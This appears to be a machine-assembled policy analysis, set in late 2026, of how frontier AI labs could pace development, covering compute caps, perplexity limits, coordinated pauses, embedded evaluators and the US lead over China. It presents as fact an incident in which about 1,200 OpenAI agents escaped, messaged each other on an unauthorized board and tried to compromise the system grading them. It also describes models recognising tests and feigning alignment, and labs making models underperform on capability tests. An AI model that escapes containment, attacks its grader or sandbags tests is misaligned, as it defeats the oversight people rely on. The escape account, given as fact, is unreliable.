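If all the leading labs limit training together, no better model draws their customers away, so the extra revenue lasts longer. Labs do research partly to gain an advantage over their rivals, and a lab needs less research to keep that advantage if its rivals slow down too. A shortage of compute therefore lowers the cost of shared restraint more than the cost of one lab holding back alone.

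The shortage of compute also gives some protection to a lab that holds back alone, because its customers can leave only if a rival has the chips to serve them. Rivals that own their chips may have more capacity to take those customers. Anthropic has complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and won't supply all the capacity it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026).

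### Limits on training, release and internal use

A limit that covers only final training runs would free few chips. By Denain and Wu's count, final runs take about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, or roughly 5% of all its compute. To free a fifth, as in the example, a limit would also have to cover experiments and the generation of training data. Otherwise a lab could use the freed chips for more experiments, which would weaken the limit and bring in no money from customers.

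Delaying a release frees hardly any chips, because the lab has already trained the model. The cost is the difference between what customers would have paid for the new model and what they pay for the old one. Fortune (2026) suggested in June that OpenAI might fear losing billions in revenue to a government order like the one Anthropic received, and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries.

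The cost of a delay depends on how well the lab's existing models sell. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, yet its revenue in the second quarter was 145% higher than in the first. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, largely because customers were unimpressed by GPT-6.2, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. If a disappointing model can stop growth that quickly, a long delay might do so too. A shortage of compute would reduce the effect, since a lab with customers waiting can sell all the output of its old models.

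Limiting the use of AI for research inside the lab doesn't reduce sales at first, and it frees the chips that were running research agents. But the lab later makes slower progress on every future model. If, as METR found, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, giving up all of that help would cut the pace almost in half.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic's core business plan comes down to recursive self-improvement, and he reads the filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that, apart from admitting embedded evaluators, Anthropic will pace itself only if the whole industry does. If he is right, a limit on internal use would be the hardest limit for Anthropic to accept alone, even though it does the least damage to current revenue. This may help explain why Anthropic's wait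 before using a new model in research is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

### Chips that pile up during a limit

Some opponents argue that a pause could make AI progress more dangerous after it ends. If labs keep adding chips while a limit on training is in place, they will be able to train much larger models as soon as it is lifted. This unused capacity is called a compute overhang. Demis Hassabis's objection to a ten-year moratorium, described earlier, is an extreme version of this argument.

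Suppose a limit freezes the size of training runs for two years while labs keep buying enough chips to stay on the recent trend of fivefold growth a year. When the limit ends, a lab could train a model with 25 times as much compute as the last one. Without the limit, somebody would probably have trained a model of intermediate size, and researchers could have studied its dangers first. If better methods also tripled how much each operation achieves every year, the new model would have the equivalent of 225 times as much compute.

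Strong demand from customers makes the problem worse. During a shortage, a lab that can't train larger models still has good reason to buy chips, because it can use them to serve customers and move them to training later. In a glut, the lab would probably order fewer chips, so the overhang would be smaller. A shortage therefore makes a limit on training cheaper but riskier to lift suddenly.

One solution is a limit that rises gradually. The table compares three limits that each last two years, assuming that labs have enough chips for runs 25 times the original size.

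| Limit on the size of training runs | Largest run allowed after two years | Possible jump if the limit then ends |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1 times the original size | 25-fold |
| Doubles every year | 4 times | About 6-fold |
| Triples every year | 9 times | About 3-fold |

Regulators could also lift a frozen limit in stages. If, after the two-year freeze, they let the maximum size grow tenfold each year, the limit would take more than four and a half years to catch up with the old trend. But training compute would grow faster during that time than it did before the limit, so this would spread the jump out without eliminating it. The labs would have a strong incentive to lobby for a faster return, since they would own chips they weren't allowed to use for training.

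Supporters of a slowdown also argue that it would give researchers time to make models safer. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capability levels could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). A sudden jump after that research might then be safer than steady progress without it. This depends on how much researchers can learn from existing models. If the most dangerous behavior appears only in more capable models, two years of study may leave researchers poorly prepared for a 25-fold jump.

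The jump might also be smaller than this. Labs could already train larger models than they do by taking chips from experiments or customers, so having enough chips doesn't mean a lab will use them for one enormous run. It would first have to test its methods at intermediate sizes, which would take time and give outsiders some warning. Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year either. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic may rapidly increase their share of the world's compute over the next few years, but that continued scaling after that would require an economic transformation. If training compute then grew only as fast as the world's supply of chips, about 2.6-fold a year, a two-year freeze would lead to a sevenfold jump instead of a 25-fold one.

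### What a fall in demand would do

A slump could slow AI development without any agreement, because labs that couldn't raise money would order fewer chips and run fewer experiments. Investors already fear something like this. Shares in SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, fell by as much as 10% after the news that OpenAI had missed its revenue target, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. Kyle Rodda, an analyst quoted in the article, said the autumn's falling share prices reflected fears of weak AI revenue and a pullback in investment.

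At first, however, a slump might speed up training. Labs have to pay for many of their chips whether or not customers use them. If customers of the lab in the example used a third less, compute worth $100 million a month would become idle. The lab could use it for research at almost no extra cost, which would raise its research compute by a seventh. Training would slow only when the lab's contracts ran out or it could no longer pay for them.

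Idle chips would also make some safety work cheaper, such as OpenAI's new monitoring. During a shortage, monitoring uses chips that could be serving paying customers, but in a glut those chips might otherwise go unused.

A slowdown caused by a lack of money would still be a poor substitute for an agreement. It would hit the labs with the weakest finances hardest, whether or not they were the most reckless. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab could continue with money from their parent companies' other businesses. The slowdown would involve no inspections and would end as soon as investors regained confidence.

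Financial trouble could also make a lab take more risks, a pattern economists call gambling for resurrection. Suppose a lab close to bankruptcy has a 20% chance of surviving if it tests its next model carefully and a 40% chance if it rushes the release, but rushing also carries a 5% chance of causing a serious accident. The owners may prefer to rush, because they have little to lose if the accident happens and other people would bear most of the harm.

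There is little evidence yet of how AI labs behave in such a situation. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported in March that companies were weakening their safeguards in the race to be first. Its main example was Anthropic's February change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. But Anthropic was not in financial trouble. Its first-quarter revenue was about $4.7 billion, slightly more than in all of 2025, according to figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Rivalry can evidently weaken a lab's commitments even while demand is booming.

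OpenAI is a better test of how a slump would affect restraint. It canceled a model's release over safety concerns at the end of September, after a quarter of accelerating sales growth. Two months later, its annualized revenue was nearly 20% below what it had expected for the fourth quarter, and it was preparing to launch new models for markets such as cybersecurity. If one of those models failed a safety test, OpenAI would be under more financial pressure to release it anyway than it was in September.

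## What an agreement would limit and how compliance could be checked

A lab that badly needs revenue will look for the cheapest way to satisfy a limit, so it matters a lot what the limit measures. An agreement could cap the compute used in a training run, a model's results on tests of dangerous abilities, its accuracy at predicting text, or the use of AI to improve AI. Under any of these limits, a lab could technically comply while its models kept improving.

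### Amodei's three steps

Two worries led to Dario Amodei's September 2026 plan, which the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind soon endorsed. The first was recursive self-improvement, which he thinks had drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped, and hundreds of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

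His first step is for every frontier lab to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. They would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the lab follows its stated practices, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In the second step, labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) lists capability thresholds and computing budgets among the possible limits. Amodei thinks regulation is the most effective method because it also covers labs that won't cooperate, but he wants the labs to start on voluntary standards while legislators work on laws.

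The third step extends coordination to authoritarian governments, above all China's. The Los Angeles Times describes four levels of agreement, from the most feasible to the hardest:

1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
2. tests before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body;
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement;
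4. a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or even a pause.

Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order. In November he turned part of the plan into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing.

Il Foglio's commentator doubts that stopping agents from escaping a badly configured test environment requires a global agreement on speed. Certified containment, fast incident reports and full liability for negligent releases would address that problem directly. They would do less about Amodei's other worry, that AI will improve faster than people can learn to control it.

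Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the plan is too weak for that problem. He expects that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and probably an international deal. A limit meant to last that long would have to keep working as training methods improved.

### Caps on compute and on test results

The four quantities differ in how early a lab can tell that it is about to exceed a limit and in who else could find out.

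| Quantity | When the lab knows it | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | Before the run starts | The lab, with a cloud provider's records as a partial check |
| Results on tests of dangerous abilities | After training, and sometimes long after | The lab, or outside testers with good access to the model |
| Accuracy at predicting text | During pre-training | Anyone able to run the unfinished model on the agreed text |
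| Use of AI to improve AI | Continuously | The lab, or an evaluator who can read its internal records |

A lab can calculate the operations in a run in advance, which makes a compute cap easy to plan for. But labs keep getting more out of each operation, so a fixed cap would let results keep improving. If a cap limited every run to 10²⁷ operations while better methods tripled what an operation achieves each year, then after two years a run that obeyed the cap would accomplish as much as one of 9 × 10²⁷ operations would have at the start. To hold results steady, the cap would have to fall by two thirds a year, and whoever set it would need to know how fast the labs' secret methods were improving. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus similarly argued in November that efficiency gains appear to account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

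A lab could also exploit the definition of a run. It might train a model up to the cap, declare it finished, and use it as the starting point for a "new" run. It might have an older model write training data, or let the finished model reason for longer before answering. A stricter rule could count every operation that contributed to a model, including those spent on its predecessors and its data. That would require years of bookkeeping and still wouldn't cover the extra reasoning. Amodei himself concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

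Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that governments could instead limit the electricity, water and other resources that data centers use. That would restrain experiments as well as final training runs, but it would also take computing power away from customers and safety research.

Test results come closer to measuring what people fear. An agreement could forbid a lab to continue with a model that can, for example, break into well-defended computer systems until the lab has adequate safeguards. But the lab has to build the model before anyone can test it, and testers can only look for abilities they have thought of. Tests also go out of date. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, notes that GPT-4 had largely exhausted the benchmarks people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

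A cap also reverses companies' usual incentive to seek high scores, because a lab close to the limit would want its model to do badly. It could test the model with poor tools or too little time, or submit an earlier version. The model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to have enough expertise to notice when this makes a test fail, for example because the model is pretending to be aligned.

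### Pachocki's limit on perplexity

On November 22, 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argued that labs should compare their models by perplexity and agree on limits based on it and other measurements. Using perplexity doesn't depend on guessing which abilities will appear.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. For a text of t tokens, *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* gives the standard formula

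perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, and exp(1.39) is 4. The model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Press reports gave OpenAI's perplexity scores as 0.99 and lower, but these are values of log-perplexity, because perplexity can't go below 1, the score of a model that predicts every token correctly with certainty. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average before the final exponential. In the three-token example it is 1.39. The conversions below assume natural logarithms, the usual convention for this loss.

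| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

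(The averages in the last column are geometric means.)

Pachocki wants labs to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 range, and how to challenge one another's safety cases for them, before anyone uses such a model. He also wants a first limit that no lab crosses until its ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor checks the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not specify the first limit or give a date for it.

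A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a compute cap because it accounts for better training methods. If a lab finds one, its model's perplexity falls even when the lab uses no more chips. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many such methods in quick succession as early as 2027.

Comparing models from different labs is harder because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a second lab splits the same three-token text into six tokens, and its model also gives the whole text a probability of 1/64. The two models predict equally well, but the second lab divides the same total by six instead of three, so its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. Measuring bits per byte solves this. Both models need 6 bits to encode the text, so if the text is 12 bytes long, both score 0.5 bits per byte.

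Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, recommended this measure when he published the score for MAI-2 Base. Microsoft could directly compare its model with OpenAI's only because it uses the same tokens and had access to OpenAI's test text.

That text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Other labs can't reproduce a score on a secret text, but a public text may end up in somebody's training data. A neutral evaluator could keep the text and run every lab's models on it. The choice of text would still matter, since a lab could lower its score and make its model look less capable than it was by leaving similar material out of pre-training and teaching it to the model later. Pachocki acknowledges a milder form of this problem, which is that skill at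 predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

The biggest gap is that a model can do much more if it works through a problem in writing before it answers, but this reasoning doesn't lower its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2's perplexity was little better than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and other training after the first stage. An agreement among labs in 2023 not to go far below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

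Mowshowitz also questions whether better prediction caused the jump in mathematics at 0.76, since many other things about the models were improving at the same time. He still considers perplexity a good candidate to be one of several measures.

A fixed drop in log-perplexity doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Part of any text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how much. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 on OpenAI's code would remove 44% of the avoidable error if the lowest achievable score were 0.60, but only 15% if it were 0.30. Labs that set evenly spaced limits could therefore allow much larger jumps in ability than they intended.

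Anthropic has not published comparable scores. Mowshowitz says the company prefers tests of capability but has not named a specific measure. He thinks securities law may partly explain its silence, because the restricted period after its stock market listing lasts until December 14.

### Limits on AI that improves AI

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would address the main cause of the recent acceleration, but labs would first have to agree on what it limits. Pachocki describes full recursive self-improvement as a process that runs with no human oversight. A lab could comply with a ban worded that way by having an employee approve each step, however hastily. He also thinks the definition misses the danger that AI could greatly accelerate progress just by finding better pre-training methods, even if people still ran the rest of the process.

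Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capabilities research is easier to specify, but it delays the next model by less than 14 days because researchers can keep using the previous one. For example, if a new model doubles the speed of research and the next generation would take 60 days with its help, the wait would add 7 days, because researchers would complete 7 days' worth of the faster work during it.

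| Waiting period | Time to the next generation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | – |
| 14 days (Anthropic now) | 67 days | 12% |
| 60 days (low end of Amodei's proposal for the law) | 90 days | 50% |
| 90 days (high end) | 105 days | 75% |

On these assumptions, the six waits in Häggström's scenario would buy about six weeks rather than twelve.

A lab could make even a long wait less effective by training models in smaller steps, so that the previous version was always nearly as good as the new one. It could also use a model before training officially ended, or describe capabilities research as safety work. Only someone with access to the lab's internal records could detect these practices.

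An agreement might instead cap the amount of work that agents do. This could be measured by spending on tokens, which OpenAI puts at $2,400 a day for the median researcher, but the same budget buys more research whenever tokens get cheaper or agents get better.

Amodei compares a speed limit on AI self-improvement to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody has built a tool to measure how fast AI improves itself. The closest thing so far is METR's estimate that AI help had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic. METR had staff inside the company when it published that estimate, and a government would not have such access to a rival country's labs.

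### Coordinated pausing

An agreement doesn't have to set a cap in advance. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that when one lab discovers a sufficiently dangerous ability in a model, all labs should stop related work. The table compares the five steps in their proposal with what was in place by early December 2026.

| Step | The 2023 design | Closest equivalent in 2026 |
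|---|---|---|
| 1. Test | Labs or outsiders test every frontier model for dangerous abilities | Labs test their own models, with some outside help |
| 2. Individual pause | A lab whose model fails stops work on it and on similar models | OpenAI's pause of some training in the summer |
| 3. Coordinated pause | The other labs hear of the failure and pause similar work | No known commitment |
| 4. Investigation | The lab contains the model, finds out why it failed and makes it safer | METR's published investigation of the Hugging Face break-in |
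| 5. Resumption | Labs restart once they meet agreed safety thresholds | OpenAI chose its own conditions for resuming |

Besides pausing training in steps 2 and 3, labs would hold back the release of similar models, restrict access to those already on the market and stop publishing related research, so that nobody else could quickly build the same thing. Since no lab can recall a model that people have downloaded, Alaga and Schuett say participants shouldn't release frontier models openly.

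Labs could learn of another developer's failed test from that developer, from a public announcement, or from an auditor that worked for all of them and had a contractual right to warn them. Alaga and Schuett considered four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, labs pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the other three, labs agree among themselves to pause, sign contracts with a shared auditor, or are required by law to pause.

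In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the scheme leaves two central terms undefined: how dangerous a capability has to be, and which models are "similar".

In August, for example, OpenAI paused because Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for hacking. The scheme would have required Anthropic to pause any similar model, but Anthropic could have replied that its models were different or better protected, and nobody had the authority to settle the question. A lab with weaker models might also have escaped the pause and used the time to catch up.

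Countries have made a little more progress on warning each other. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could carry the warning in step 3 but wouldn't oblige anyone to act on it.

### Compute records and inspections of data centers

A lab's records of what its chips did each day could reveal a large run that broke a compute cap. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so their cloud providers have separate records of how many chips they used and for how long. That check is weaker for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies own the chips and also use them for other business.

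The records would have to be accurate to catch a small violation. With all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about two weeks. If the company secretly set aside 5% of its chips, the run would take almost nine months. Outside estimates are far too rough to reveal the missing 5%, since the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's total is 75% above the bottom. A secret run ten times as large would be much easier to spot, because finishing it in nine months would take half the company's chips.

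Inspectors who visited data centers could count the chips, compare the electricity use with the records and look for equipment that the lab had not declared. They would miss chips at sites they didn't know about, and they would struggle to tell what the chips they found were doing. The New Indian Express points out that, from outside, a data center training a new model looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Even from inside, the two are hard to distinguish when a model in training is practicing tasks.

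Inspectors could rerun part of a randomly chosen logged job to check whether the result matched. They would need the lab's code and data to do this, and labs guard both closely. Compute records also would not show that a researcher had found a way to train an equally capable model with a third of the operations.

Treaty negotiators have sometimes limited only what they could observe. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but allowed underground tests. A similar approach to AI would cap very large training runs without restricting experiments or better methods.

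### Evaluators inside the labs

Resident evaluators can learn much that chip records leave out. They can ask what a run is for, check that the lab has submitted its real model for testing, and look for signs that researchers are using a new model during its waiting period.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing what was removed.

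METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. An evaluator at the middle level gets more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval. According to Infobae, Anthropic considers some details of its training and compute too sensitive to publish, so the public has to rely on evaluators' conclusions about them. The ban on sharing model designs may also make it harder for METR to judge how much of the company's progress comes from better methods.

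Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can read only a fraction of what a company like Anthropic produces. He noted that big banks have teams of resident examiners who follow practices established over decades. He calls Anthropic's arrangement a pilot and wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capability. Evaluators at one lab also learn nothing about a rival that refuses to admit them.

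Independence is another problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consultancy that is another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's own requirement that its evaluators be financially independent of it. Paying evaluators at every lab from a shared fund, and having someone other than the labs assign them, would remove much of the conflict of interest.

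Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

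Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Five days later, METR proposed that labs let evaluators interview staff in private and disclose any limits on their access. Anthropic's rule is clearer because it lets employees tell METR anything they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from the listed exceptions.

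## Rivals outside the agreement

Evaluators and compute records provide no information about a lab that refuses to take part. Many opponents think this makes pacing self-defeating, because labs that worry about safety would slow down and lose the lead to labs that don't.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts" (80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*). Trump expects a winner and a loser, and probably no second place (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that nothing else will matter if China takes the lead (ABC Color, *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium for the same reason (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026).

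Recursive self-improvement makes this argument much stronger, because a developer that is a few months ahead when the process begins might stay ahead permanently. A brief slowdown could then give control of the technology to a developer that had ignored calls for caution.

Dario Amodei wrote in September, in a passage Berkowitz quotes, that pacing "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". If democracies slow by more than that lead, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead and create a significant national security risk.

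### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leaders are L months ahead, meaning that outsiders now have the capability the leaders had L months ago, and that both have been improving at the same speed. The leaders then slow to a fraction r of that speed while the outsiders carry on as before. In each month that passes, the outsiders make a full month of progress and the leaders make only r, so the lead shrinks by 1 − r months. It therefore lasts

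L/(1 − r) months

At two-thirds speed, a six-month lead shrinks by a third of a month every month and lasts 18 months.

| Leaders' speed | How long a six-month lead lasts | Progress the leaders make in that time | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 6 months | None | 6 months |
| One half | 12 months | 6 months' worth | 6 months |
| Two thirds | 18 months | 12 months' worth | 6 months |
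| Nine tenths | 60 months | 54 months' worth | 6 months |

The last column is the same in every row because, whatever speed the leaders choose, they can delay their progress by a total of L months before somebody overtakes them. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment research, and a six-month lead can't provide that unless the outsiders slow down too.

He also argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little, according to the Los Angeles Times. Whether he is right depends on how much AI is speeding up the outsiders' research. METR found that AI help had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. If US labs gave up all of that help while Chinese labs had none, both would move at the old speed and the lead would stay the same. If Chinese labs had the same help, US labs would move at about half the Chinese labs' speed, and a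 six-month lead would last a year. Chinese labs have at least begun using AI this way, since MiniMax says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training, according to CNAS (2026).

### The gap with China

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best US models by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The strongest Chinese model of the summer was probably Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot claims it matches the best American models, but the US and British governments jointly judged it about six months behind in hacking ability, according to an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

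Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East in April that open models trailed closed ones by about three to six months.

These comparisons use public release dates, which probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, adds two months to the lead because US labs often keep their best models in-house for a while and Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Anthropic, for example, initially held back Mythos. According to a forecast cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a Chinese lab will match Mythos by February 2027. That would be eight months after Anthropic stopped holding the model back, but a year after it started doing so.

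The formula also needs care when the speed of progress changes. These estimates measure how long ago the leaders had the capability that the followers have now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking one, which is how long the followers will need to reach today's frontier. Suppose US labs are seven months ahead but moved at double speed for the last three of those months. They made ten months' worth of progress at the old speed, so a rival still moving at that speed would need ten months to reach today's frontier, and a rival that sped up would need less.

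The top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated from past trends that this advantage alone should put US labs about 13 months ahead. Chinese labs are only about half that far behind, so something else must be helping them.

### Following in the leaders' slipstream

The Institute for Progress thinks the main explanation is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of conducting 151 million exchanges in three months. China's government calls distillation a common industry practice and accuses Washington of a double standard.

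ChinaTalk's writer compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy. The labs can do this through distillation, by copying proven methods, or by waiting a few months to buy the same training data for far less. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Several labs followed with their own reasoning models within months, sometimes using much less compute.

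If outsiders rely on the leaders for part of their progress, they will slow down when the leaders do. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 months behind the American frontier without distilling American models, and that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap.

Suppose US labs slow to two thirds of their former speed while Chinese labs' own work continues at full speed. If Chinese progress depends equally on that work and on US advances, it slows to five sixths of its former speed. The US lead then shrinks by a sixth of a month every month, so a six-month lead lasts 36 months, instead of the 18 it would last if Chinese progress depended only on Chinese labs' own work.

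Limits on chips would slow the outsiders' own work, and loosening them could speed it up. The table shows how long a six-month lead lasts if US labs move at two-thirds speed.

| Speed of outsiders' own work | If they learn nothing from the leaders | If learning from the leaders closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old speed | 11 months | 23 months |
| Unchanged | 18 months | 36 months |
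| 0.8 times the old speed | 45 months | 90 months |
| Two thirds of the old speed | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

The result depends heavily on the estimate for distillation, which the Institute for Progress based on scarce evidence. New safeguards could also make that estimate out of date. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. If Chinese labs could no longer copy at all, they would fall further behind, but an American slowdown would no longer slow them down. In this simple model, they would have twice as far to go but would close the gap twice as fast, so they would still overtake after 36 months.

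The form of the slowdown matters too. According to ChinaTalk, a delay in releasing models could leave the gap about the same or widen it, because Chinese labs would have to wait longer for models to copy. But it wouldn't slow research inside US labs, so it would do little about recursive self-improvement.

A limit on compute would reduce US labs' lead, but perhaps by less than people expect. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives them a 13-month lead, each doubling accounts for a little over three months. US labs that halved the compute they used for development would therefore lose about three months of their lead, and no more than that if their compute then grew as fast as China's. A fixed limit would be riskier. If Chinese labs' compute grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, they would close a 16-fold gap in just under three years.

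ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement with China and probably keep its lead. That seems right for a slowdown of about a year, which makes the objection weaker than Sacks suggests. The conclusion is much less certain for the multiyear slowdown that some safety researchers want.

### American chips in Chinese hands

The United States has some control over how fast Chinese labs progress, because those labs depend on American chips. The US produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027.

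Chinese companies buy some chips legally, including more than a million graphics cards that fall just within the export limits, and get others from smugglers. But they get the most computing power by renting chips abroad, especially in Malaysia and Singapore. US rules allow such rentals.

Enforcing export restrictions can work. When the US threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Yet Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in the White House. Anyone who thinks every month counts has a strong reason to keep the restrictions, although Sacks's push to loosen them doesn't refute his argument against pacing.

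### What China has said

Chinese state media treated the September proposals as an attempt to hold China back. On September 14 the state-owned newspaper China Daily compared the labs' plan to a club that writes its rules before saying who is invited. It added that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The Global Times, another state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

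Amodei's plan starts with labs in democracies agreeing on standards and limits, although he says its steps can overlap. He also wants tighter controls on chips and distillation to preserve the American lead. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to widen the gap, according to The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*.

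Each part of Amodei's position makes sense on its own. A longer lead gives US labs more time to be careful, and Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that it would also give the US more leverage in negotiations. But China has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place unless it gets something in return. Access to chips is an obvious offer, but selling them would shorten the lead the controls are meant to protect.

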